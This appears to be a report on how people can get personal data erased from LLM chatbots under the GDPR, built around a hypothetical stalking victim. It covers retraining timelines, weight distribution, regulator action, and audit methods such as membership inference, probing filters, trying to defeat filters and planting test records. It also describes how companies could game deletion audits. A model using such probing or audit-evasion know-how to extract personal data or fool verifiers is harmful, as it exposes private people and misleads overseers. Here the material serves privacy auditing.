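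Bos has a strong case on all of these, since she is a private person with an outdated address and a stalker. But first she has to find a chat that reveals her address. OpenAI says responses may include information about people whose details appear many times on the public internet, and hers appeared once. OpenAI also maintains, in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, that its models keep no copies of their training data, a position the Munich court rejected in a case about the lyrics of nine songs.

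Anthropic asks for similar evidence, such as a screenshot and the prompt that produced the answer. It says it doesn't link personal data in its training collection to specific people, which limits its ability to find someone's data there. Grasshoff and colleagues accept that identifying a person inside a model may be impossible today, but warn that companies could use this as a "dangerous loophole" to escape requests. The claim that identification is impossible is weaker for the training collection, because the company could at least search it for Bos's old street and the address of the rowing club's page if she supplied them.

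Google accepts objections and requests to correct inaccurate answers, either through a form or from a menu below the answer. At Meta, a person whose objection succeeds can also have the data erased, but must request this in the free-text field of the objection form. Meta seems to offer less for data it obtained elsewhere, which would include the rowing club's page. According to a Meta form quoted by Redact, a privacy software company, people cannot access, correct or delete such data. People without a Meta account can object to its use in training, according to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), but they must supply more details and documents than account holders. The authority notes that Meta had already trained its AI on public web pages.

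### New versions built on old weights

Bos still can't tell from this when a model without her data will replace the current one. The companies' notices describe the stages of training but give no timetable for starting again from random weights. She can't tell from the announcement of a new version either, because of how companies build chatbots.

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer trains a base model on an enormous collection of text. In the second, post-training, the developer refines that model with examples of good answers and ratings from people. Post-training is usually much cheaper, so a company can repeat it several times on the same base model and release each result as a new version. OpenAI says, for example, that ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations. Bos might see four new versions in a year, all built on base weights trained partly on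 the rowing club's page.

If the company used her health record only in post-training, it may disappear sooner than her address, since the next version of the model could be free of it. Her address was in the pre-training data, so it stays in the model until the company replaces the base model.

Even a new base model may contain her data. Anthropic says it may reuse training material for newer models, and that how long it keeps the material depends partly on how long the models trained on it remain in service. If nobody removes the rowing club's page from that material, the next model will train on it too.

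Deleted data can also reach a new model through text written by an older one. OpenAI says it increasingly trains on synthetic data, some of which its own models generate. If an old model that had memorised Bos's address wrote it into one of those texts, a new model could learn it even though the company had deleted the original page. This is probably rare for something that appeared only once, but a company should also search the text its older models have produced.

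### A worked example

Suppose a company starts training a new model from scratch every 180 days and releases it 30 days later. Each run leaves out the data of everyone who requested deletion before it began, and the company withdraws the old model on the day it releases the new one. Requests arrive evenly throughout the year.

Someone whose request arrives *t* days before the next run starts will wait

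*t* + 30 days

Since *t* ranges from 0 to 180 days, waits range from 30 to 210 days and average 120. Two thirds of people have a *t* above 60 and so wait more than 90 days, which is roughly the longest period the GDPR allows for a reply.

If the latest run started on 1 February, Bos's request of 1 March came too late for it. The next run starts on 31 July and its model comes out on 30 August, 182 days after she wrote. If she had written on 31 January, she would have waited 31 days.

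The table shows what happens if the company retrains more or less often. The last column uses an old estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. Training one of today's largest models may well cost more.

| Days between runs from scratch | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait | Share of waits over 90 days | Training cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 0% | $475 million |
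| 180 | 30 days | 120 days | 210 days | 67% | $158 million |
| 360 | 30 days | 210 days | 390 days | 83% | $79 million |
| 720 | 30 days | 390 days | 750 days | 92% | $40 million |

The company would have to retrain every 60 days to keep every wait for deletion within 90 days, which would cost three times as much as retraining every 180 days. If it planned those runs anyway, it would pay very little extra for deletion, but otherwise it would spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year mainly to shorten the wait.

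The number of new versions doesn't affect the average wait. If a company released one every 45 days but replaced the base model only every 720 days, people in Bos's position would still wait 390 days on average for their addresses to disappear. To find out how long people wait, a regulator should therefore ask when the company began training each base model and which versions it built on each.

The example is optimistic in two other ways. First, it allows only thirty days to train and test a large model, when training alone would have taken about five weeks for Llama 2 70B on 2,000 processors. Each extra day between the start of training and the release adds a day to everyone's wait. Second, companies often keep an old model available after releasing a new one, because business customers have built products on it. If this company did so for another 180 days, the average wait would rise from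 120 days to 300.

The filters have to work throughout this wait. If ten people a day asked for deletion and each waited 120 days on average, the company would be withholding data about 1,200 people at any one time. With a 720-day gap between base models, the number would rise to 3,900.

### Copies outside the company

The calculation also assumes that the company holds the only copy of the model. If it has distributed other copies, its obligations for them depend on how it did so, and Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three situations.

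If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company just has to replace it there, and all customers get the new model at once.

If the company has given the weights to particular customers, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell each of them about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Bos can ask the company who these customers are. On the CNIL's reading, the company would also have to send them an updated model. Suppose one customer, a hospital, had trained the weights further on its own letters to patients. Switching to the updated model would lose what that training had added, so the hospital would have to repeat it. If this took 60 days, the average wait in the example would rise to 180 days for the hospital's copy.

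The hospital may also have passed its version on to a clinic. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that companies in such chains typically know only the firms they deal with directly. The developer would therefore know about the hospital but not the clinic. Grasshoff and colleagues call versions like the clinic's "models in the dark". Bos could talk to the clinic's chatbot without knowing which company first trained it. If she wrote to the clinic, it might delete her data from its own copy and leave the hospital's and the developer's copies unchanged.

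In the third situation, the company has published the weights for anyone to download. Article 17(2) then requires it only to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of the request. Meta publishes its Llama models this way, and announced that people had downloaded them more than a billion times by March 2025. Grasshoff and colleagues cite this announcement and consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded such a model.

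Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could come with an update mechanism, like the one that installs new versions of a phone's operating system. This would reach people who are willing to update but haven't heard about the change, though not those who had copied the weights to an offline computer or switched the mechanism off because they preferred the old version. The files are also many gigabytes, and the researchers know of no established way to reduce the traffic from frequent updates.

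Developers also combine models, for instance by merging the weights of several into one. After a few such steps, it may be unclear which models a given file was made from, and updating one of those models doesn't remove the data from models already built from it.

Updates also make before-and-after attacks easier, since a recipient who keeps the old weights has full access to both versions. Naming Bos in the update notice would be worse, because every recipient would then know whose data to look for in the old file. The company should ask recipients to replace the model without saying whose request prompted it.

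For published weights, then, the interval may never end, because the company can't establish that nobody is still running the old version.

### Complaints about chatbots

People dissatisfied with a company's answer can complain to a data protection authority. One early complaint against OpenAI, probably the one noyb filed in 2024, concerned false personal data in ChatGPT's answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form*, the company refused to correct the data, saying it could not do so without affecting its ability to filter all information about the person. OpenAI could block every request containing the name, but this was too cumbersome to keep up. The complaint also accused OpenAI of responding inadequately to the person's request for access to their data.

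OpenAI added its removal form at about that time. Its current European policy no longer rules out correction, but OpenAI says it will consider requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". Anthropic also promises a reasonable effort to correct false answers, but warns that this may not always be possible. Under either policy, the company could still refuse for technical reasons, an excuse the EU regulators' task force on ChatGPT had already rejected.

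A correction can be harder than a deletion, because a filter that withholds a wrong date of birth doesn't supply the right one. To correct the date, OpenAI would have to change what the model had learned, or store the right date and supply it whenever someone asked.

There is little evidence on how quickly companies answer deletion requests. Willem van Lynden (2026) writes in *AI Right to Be Forgotten* that AI providers often require people to open an account and often miss the one-month deadline. He founded MediaMaze, a Dutch firm that files such requests for clients, so he has relevant experience but also an interest in making the process sound difficult. His article draws on more than 600 requests, but some went to search engines, and he gives no separate figures for AI companies. OpenAI's published procedure, at least, does not require an account.

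### The Irish regulator

Complaints from across the EU about many of these companies go to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because it is the lead regulator for technology firms with their European headquarters in Ireland. On 25 September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a report on its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. In those years it dealt with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X about roughly 180 AI products and services.

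This supervision is separate from the regulator's formal inquiries. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes it as voluntary and aimed at influencing products before they reach the European market. Most of the contacts ended in recommendations. The regulator credits them with significant improvements in companies' legal grounds for using data, openness, limits on the amount of data and protection of children, but does not list erasure among these improvements. The report has a chapter on the right to object, which can lead to erasure, but none on erasure itself.

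This emphasis is reasonable because nobody has to filter data, wait for retraining or trace copies when a regulator has persuaded a company to leave those data out of training. But early intervention does not help people whose data are already in a released model.

The regulator took the same approach in its latest intervention. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several global technology companies had planned to train models on private messages. The messages would have come from email and messaging accounts that users had connected to an AI agent or similar tool. After what the regulator calls extensive engagement, the companies committed not to do so. The statement doesn't name them.

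The commitment matters most to people who never used the agent. If Bos had once written to a friend about her epilepsy, and the friend later connected his mailbox to an agent, a company could have trained a model on her message without her knowing. She could not have opted out, and she would have had no reason to request deletion. The regulator calls training on private communications a serious intrusion into the lives of users and non-users, and says it breaches the GDPR.

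Several companies also committed not to train on sensitive data such as health records, though the regulator is still discussing this with them. The regulator is less strict about sensitive data than about private messages, and says companies may train on it if they comply fully with the GDPR. A company with a patient's explicit consent might meet that condition. A company could therefore have lawfully trained a model on Bos's health record even under the regulator's current position, and the statement doesn't cover what should happen to that model once she withdraws her consent.

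## How compliance before retraining could be tested

Suppose the company writes to Bos on 1 April and makes three claims: the chatbot no longer gives out her old address or her diagnosis, her data no longer influence the model's weights, and a model trained without them will replace this one on 30 August. Any of these could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test. The claim about the chatbot's answers can be tested by questioning it. Testing the claim about the weights requires working out how the model would behave if it had never seen her data, and a company that has only installed a filter shouldn't make that claim. Testing the claim about August requires records of what the company deleted and when it started training, because the present chatbot's answers can't confirm it.

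### Finding what the model holds about one person

Before testing whether a fact is gone, the company needs to know whether the model ever held it. The CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI set up an internal procedure to check, such as a list of carefully chosen prompts adapted to what the person has told them. If the company still has its training data, the regulator suggests looking for the person there first. Otherwise, the company can infer what the model might have stored from the kinds of text used to train it. It may also ask the person for prompts she believes bring out her data. Bos could supply the first half of her line in the rowing club's list, to see whether the model completes it. If it does, her right of access entitles her to the results, including examples of the answers.

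A few hand-written prompts can easily miss something, because a model may reveal a fact in reply to one wording and not another. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, built a more systematic test called WikiMem from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For Bos's address, it would work like this:

1. The tester writes the statement that Anneke Bos lives in a certain street in 11 different wordings.
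2. Software completes each wording with her real street and with 100 other streets.
3. It reads off how probable the model finds each version.
4. It corrects for streets the model finds probable for anybody, and for streets it associates with names that look like hers.
5. If her real street then ranks first, the model has linked it to her in that wording.

Suppose the model assigns the street a probability 100 times higher after "Anneke Bos" than after "this person". If invented variants of her name also raise the probability fivefold, perhaps because they sound Dutch too, only the remaining factor of 20 is specific to her name.

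Staufer tested 15 models on five facts, such as occupation and place of birth, about each of 200 people, half of them well known. On a strict measure, which is higher when a model ranks the true answer first consistently across wordings, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. When one successful wording was enough to count a fact as memorised, the same model had memorised over 80% of the facts about well-known people. Staufer thinks this looser measure may be enough legally, since the standard is what someone could retrieve by reasonably likely means. But it also counts more lucky guesses. A model that ranked 101 possible streets at random would put the right one first in at least one of 11 independent wordings about 10% of the time.

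All the prompts were in English, and everyone tested had a Wikidata entry, which Bos does not. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which people using a chatbot usually can't see. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapted it into LMP2, a browser tool for ordinary users. The tool gives the chatbot a sentence that breaks off after the first two letters of the answer and asks it to complete the last word. It repeats this with 20 random pairs of letters, in up to five wordings, and looks for the answer that keeps coming back. Checking one fact takes about 105 requests.

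### Telling a memorised fact from a lucky guess

A model can answer a question about someone correctly without remembering their data. Staufer and Morehouse used LMP2 to test GPT-4o on 303 EU residents who were not famous. For 11 of 50 features, the model was right at least 60% of the time. The best results included sex or gender (94%), sexual orientation (83%) and eye colour (74%). But a first name often reveals gender, and always answering "heterosexual" would score well. The researchers point out that the model did well on less common traits such as blue eyes, but this is weaker evidence of memory than it seems because blue eyes are much more common in Europe than worldwide.

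Their best safeguard is to ask the same questions about invented people. They compared 100 famous people with 100 invented names on eight models, and the models' answers were generally more confident for the famous people. Some models still gave confident answers for invented names, such as "+1" for the start of a phone number or "ambidextrous" for handedness. If the chatbot names epilepsy in 30% of its answers about Bos's health and in 1% of those about invented Dutch women, it has probably learned something about her, or about another Anneke Bos. If the rates are equal, its answers are guesses.

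The number of possible answers also affects how easily a detail can be guessed. A follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), puts the chance of guessing a full date of birth below one in 35,000. A full home address is at least as hard to guess. A diagnosis is much easier, especially if the prompt mentions that she stopped driving.

Even a comparison with invented names can't establish whether an answer came from memorization or inference, because the two look the same in the output, as Staufer and colleagues stress. The difference matters a great deal for the claim about the weights, but hardly at all for the claim that the chatbot no longer reveals her diagnosis.

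### Probing before and after blocking

To test the filter, the company can ask the chatbot about Bos's address many times with the filter off and then with it on. Suppose it finds 100 leaks in 2,000 probes before blocking and none in 2,000 afterwards. If the true leak rate is *p* and the probes are independent, the chance of finding no leaks is

(1 − *p*)^2,000

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. At that rate, 10,000 real queries about her address would still produce about 15 leaks.

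| Independent probes | Leaks found | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks this allows in 10,000 similar queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 300 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.15% | 15 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 0 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

Probes are rarely independent. Suppose the company writes 40 questions and asks each 50 times. If the filter either always catches a given wording or always misses it, the repeats add no information, so the company has effectively run 40 tests and the upper bound on the leak rate is about 7%. The software that counts leaks can also miss some. If it detects only 80% of them, the bound for 2,000 independent probes rises from 0.15% to 0.19%.

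More importantly, the bound covers only questions like the ones the company asked, and the stalker will ask in ways the company didn't think of. Testers should therefore also try to defeat the filter. They should report each success separately instead of averaging it into a rate, because one wording that works every time is a serious failure even if the other 1,999 probes found nothing.

Finding nothing with the filter on is weak evidence that it works if the model rarely gave out the address with the filter off. If the unfiltered model gives out the address once in 5,000 answers, 2,000 probes have a 67% chance of finding nothing even without a filter. To show that the filter works at all, the company could briefly add to it a public fact that the model certainly knows, such as the address of Utrecht's town hall, and check that the chatbot stops giving it.

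### Comparing the model with one that never saw the data

If the company has edited the weights, the ideal comparison is a model trained the same way without Bos's data. As a shortcut, many studies use membership inference to test whether the deleted records still stand out from records the model never saw. The usual score, AUC, is the probability that the test ranks a random deleted record above a random unseen one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and researchers often take it as a sign that the model has forgotten the deleted records.

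Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested that assumption. They fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them, which should have produced scores of about 0.5. With scientific abstracts, both repeated versions scored 0.47. With passages from books, they scored 0.12 and 0.26, so the test would have rejected a valid deletion. The likely cause is that the comparison passages came from a different set of books. When Gulati and Wunder compared against unused passages from the same set, the model that had scored 0.26 scored 0.52.

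A good score can be just as misleading. One aggressive edit brought the membership score to 0.501 but wrecked the model in two of three runs. Gulati and Wunder therefore require an edited model to pass several checks at once. The membership score must be between 0.45 and 0.55. The model's error on the deleted records must move at least half as far as retraining would move it, while its error on the other records changes little. The model must also remain nearly as good at predicting other text. Exact retraining passed every check on the abstracts, but no setting they tried for three approximate methods did. The models had at most 1.5 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

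This test suits Bos's health record if the company used the record only in a short round of fine-tuning. But repeating that round without her record would give the company a model free of it, and the company should put that model into service. Gulati and Wunder suggest retraining in this way only a few times, to check that the test works, and then using the test on edits that take less computation. The address came in during pre-training, so the company will have no retrained model to compare against before August.

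In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) argue that a company owes the person evidence of deletion as well as the deletion itself. They compare the probabilities that the original and edited models give to the deleted data. If the original gave Bos's street a probability of 90% and the edited model gives it 0.1%, the edit has made the street 900 times less likely. A company could show her that the probability of her data changed this much while the probability of other people's data barely changed. None of the eleven editing methods they tested on invented authors provided such evidence while also forgetting well, preserving other knowledge and hiding from outsiders which data the company had deleted.

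Their proposed solution is less convincing. For methods that leave too small a gap, they train the model further until the gap is large enough, which amounts to training it to pass the audit. The chatbot then uses the *original* model to draft answers and discards any that the comparison flags. This may filter answers well, but the weights that learned Bos's data are still in use. A large gap also shows only that the model changed, and the postcode tests showed that an edit can make the right answer suspiciously unlikely.

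### Why one record is hard to trace

Without a comparison model, Bos probably couldn't even use membership inference to tell reliably whether the chatbot trained on her record. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known methods at a scale no outsider could afford. They trained over 4,000 models on random halves of large text collections. For each text, they compared models trained on it with models that weren't, using 128 models in each attack. When they trained the target model realistically, with one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for their largest model, with a billion weights, it was 0.553.

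Methods that need less computation do worse. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that no attack had an AUC significantly better than chance on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Earlier papers had reported AUCs around 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues explain that many of them compared older texts with texts published after the model's training ended, which a test can tell apart by subject matter without detecting training.

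The most informative experiment for a case like Bos's is probably the one in Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues' *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs, inserted one document from each pair at random, and compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which had trained on the same data apart from the substitutions. Even with such a similar model for comparison, the AUC for new documents inserted once was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source identified 31.4%.

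Repetition made detection much easier. The test caught most scientific papers once the model had seen each between four and eight times. By the end of the stage, documents inserted in roughly its first sixth kept at most 21% of their peak effect. A test would therefore very probably miss Bos's address, but it might find her health record if the company fine-tuned on it several times.

A positive result would also be hard to use as proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that someone in Bos's position would have to show that her test rarely gives a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on her record. Bos can't measure how often that happens, because she doesn't know what else was in the training data and can't retrain the model without her record. It would be much stronger evidence if the chatbot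 reproduced her record word for word.

A negative result is even weaker evidence. *SMI* (2026) uses the term "illusory forgetting" for the mistake of concluding that a model has forgotten data because an attack failed. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it, so the chatbot could still reveal her address even if the membership score is poor.

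Membership inference is more useful for catching bad editing methods. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses successful attacks to calculate a minimum for epsilon, the number that limits how far an edited model may differ from a retrained one. The minimum was very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, but often in the tens or higher for methods without one. An epsilon of 10 allows an outcome to be 22,000 times more likely in the edited model than in a retrained one. Because the audit finds only a minimum, a low result doesn't show that an edit worked.

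### Planting test records

Testing many records together works far better than testing one. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs of documents would give an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on the inserted ones, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when they had only the published model from before that training stage.

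A company could use this to check its deletion procedure. Before its next round of fine-tuning, it would write 20 matched pairs of records about fictional patients and toss a coin to decide which record in each pair to include in the training data. Later it would delete the 20 included records the same way it deletes real ones. If the model still assigns them a higher probability than their partners, the procedure has failed. Twenty pairs may be too few, since Banaei and colleagues inserted whole documents, while a patient's record may be only a few lines. The company could also include each record several times, but only if it does the same with real records.

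Planted records have a statistical advantage because the company knows how a model would behave without them. For example, the company could give a fictional patient a random six-digit file number. A model that has never seen the number has a one-in-a-million chance of ranking it first among all the possibilities. For this kind of reason, Zhang, Das and colleagues accept planted data as sound proof of training.

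But planting doesn't work for a model that has already finished training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses identifiers that already occur in the training text. Testers can create new identifiers of the same type afterwards and check whether the model assigns higher probability to the originals, without retraining the model or having set data aside beforehand. The paper reports 30,637 types of such identifiers in the Pile, a public training collection.

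None of these tests checks Bos's own record. Grasshoff and colleagues note that a model's general tendency to leak may not settle one person's request, and that only someone who controls the training can plant records. If the model passes the test on the 20 fictional patients, Bos has some reason to trust the company's procedure, but an unusual detail in her record may have left a stronger trace in the model than anything in theirs.

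### A company that wants to pass

These tests assume the company is honest. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, considers a company that controls the training, can alter the logs and can adjust the final model to pass a check. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) points out that a company can make records look forgotten without deleting anything if it knows which ones a person will check.

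A stricter approach requires the company to log the data and weights at each step of retraining, so that a verifier can repeat the steps and confirm that the deleted data never appear. Trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs can make such a log harder to falsify. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a dishonest company could pass both this kind of check and tests with planted data while preserving information from the records it was supposed to remove. Their result concerns companies that claim to have retrained from scratch, which is the strongest claim a company can make.

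Verification can still be useful because a chatbot company has little to gain from an elaborate fraud over one person's address. The company is more likely to be careless, or to block the exact questions it expects an auditor to ask. An outside auditor who keeps the questions secret can catch that. The auditor can also compare the training logs with other evidence, such as bills for computing time and the dates when the company copied the weights.

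### A test plan for Bos

The plan below uses the timetable from the earlier example, in which the next training run starts on 31 July and its model comes out on 30 August. The last column separates what a source recommends from what is only a proposal.

| When | What happens | Recommended or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 March | Baseline: the auditor questions the model with filters and web search off, and asks the same about invented people | The CNIL recommends chosen prompts, and Staufer and colleagues recommend comparison with generic baselines. Switching off the other components is a proposal |
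| By 25 March | The auditor repeats the questions with the block on, adds secret ones and tests several languages | Proposal. Staufer and colleagues warn that English-only tests are of limited value |
| By 25 March | The auditor asks about other people called Anneke Bos | Proposal. Staufer and colleagues warn that shared names can distort results |
| 1 April | The company sends Bos the results and commits to the dates in July and August | The CNIL recommends explaining how the company responded. The fixed dates are a proposal |
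| After every change to the model, filter or system prompt | The auditor repeats the tests | Proposal |
| 31 July | The auditor searches the new training data for both items and confirms that training starts from random weights | Proposal |
| 30 August | The auditor tests the new model without the filter, and the company withdraws the old one | The CNIL recommends supplying the updated model and publicising updates. The test is a proposal |

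*Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) supports the first step. Its procedure includes an optional check in which a trusted third party confirms that a person's data are in the model before the company removes them. An outsider is useful because a company can avoid having to fix anything by searching half-heartedly and finding nothing.

The languages should include Dutch and English, plus others that the chatbot handles well but the filter might not. In one of the earlier studies, a filter caught every question in English but missed most of them in Chinese. If the auditor splits 2,000 probes across five languages, each gets 400, and finding no leaks in a language only limits its leak rate to 0.75%. Lowering that limit to 0.15% in every language takes 10,000 probes for the address and another 10,000 for the diagnosis. At a tenth of a cent per answer, each round would cost the company $20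 per person. Testing all 1,200 people whose data it would be withholding at any one time would cost $24,000, so the company would probably run the full test only after major updates and a smaller sample after minor ones.

The questions about other people named Anneke Bos should show that the chatbot still discusses the professor's published work, and that it refuses to give her home address in the same words it uses for the patient's. The auditor may need to add "the professor" or "from Utrecht" to distinguish the two women. Staufer and colleagues caution that such details can push a model towards stereotypes, so questions about invented people should include the same details.

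Retesting is necessary even if nobody has changed the filter. Gulati and Wunder trained their models on 200 new records without deleting anything, and the models' error on the tracked records moved by 6% to 13% of the amount that a real deletion would have caused. A small change in the right direction after an update is therefore not a sign that Bos's data are fading. An update could also make the filter easier to bypass, for example by adding a language or a new tool.

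The dated commitment is the easiest part to check and probably the one that protects Bos best. The GDPR already helps a little, because its right of access covers how long a company will keep personal data, or how it decides how long. The CNIL applies this to models, so Bos can ask when the company plans to retire the present one. The CNIL also suggests, but doesn't require, that developers keep an index of the addresses of the web pages they copied. With such an index, the auditor could find the rowing club's page in seconds during the July search, but finding other copies of the members' list would require searching the text itself.

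If the company postpones the run, it should tell Bos the new date and the reason before 31 July. If the auditor finds a leak, the company should fix it immediately, even if the average rate is still acceptable.

### The privacy cost of testing

To check whether the chatbot reveals Bos's diagnosis, the auditor needs her name, old address and illness. A test file with these details for 1,200 people would be an attractive target for thieves. Testing also puts her data into the chat logs. If the company trains on those logs, 20,000 questions about Anneke Bos could teach the next model far more about her than one web page did. The company must therefore keep test conversations out of training and delete them once it has counted the leaks.

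If Bos tested the chatbot herself, she would expose personal data. LMP2's developers do not keep the true answers that users enter, but the chatbot's provider receives the name and the two-letter fragments. Fewer than 3% of participants chose to test their phone number or a medical condition, although these were among the things that worried people most in an earlier survey. A company can avoid this exposure by testing the model on its own servers, using the record she has already asked it to delete. It would have to keep a copy of that record for the test, where the chatbot and the training software cannot access it.

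Testing also puts other people's privacy at risk, because a prompt meant to extract Bos's address may extract someone else's. Grasshoff and colleagues raise this risk and doubt that the GDPR can oblige a company to run such audits. They read Article 11 as prohibiting a controller from processing extra information solely to identify someone. That reading seems too strict, because the article only frees the controller from any obligation to do so and allows the person to supply the information herself, as Bos would. To protect everyone else, software could compare each answer with her details and discard any that don't match before a human reads them.

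Comparing models before and after an edit creates another privacy risk, because the company must keep the old weights, which may contain the data it is supposed to delete. Gulati and Wunder found that someone with both versions could rank deleted records above retained ones almost perfectly. If one record in 100 had been deleted, between 37% and 79% of the records flagged by their two best methods would be deleted ones. An employee with both versions and a list of patients could therefore guess fairly well who had asked for their data to be deleted. On 30 August, the company should destroy the old weights and the copy of Bos's record. Staufer and colleagues recommend that audits record the prompts, model version, times and number of requests. The company can keep all of these except the prompts, which name Bos.
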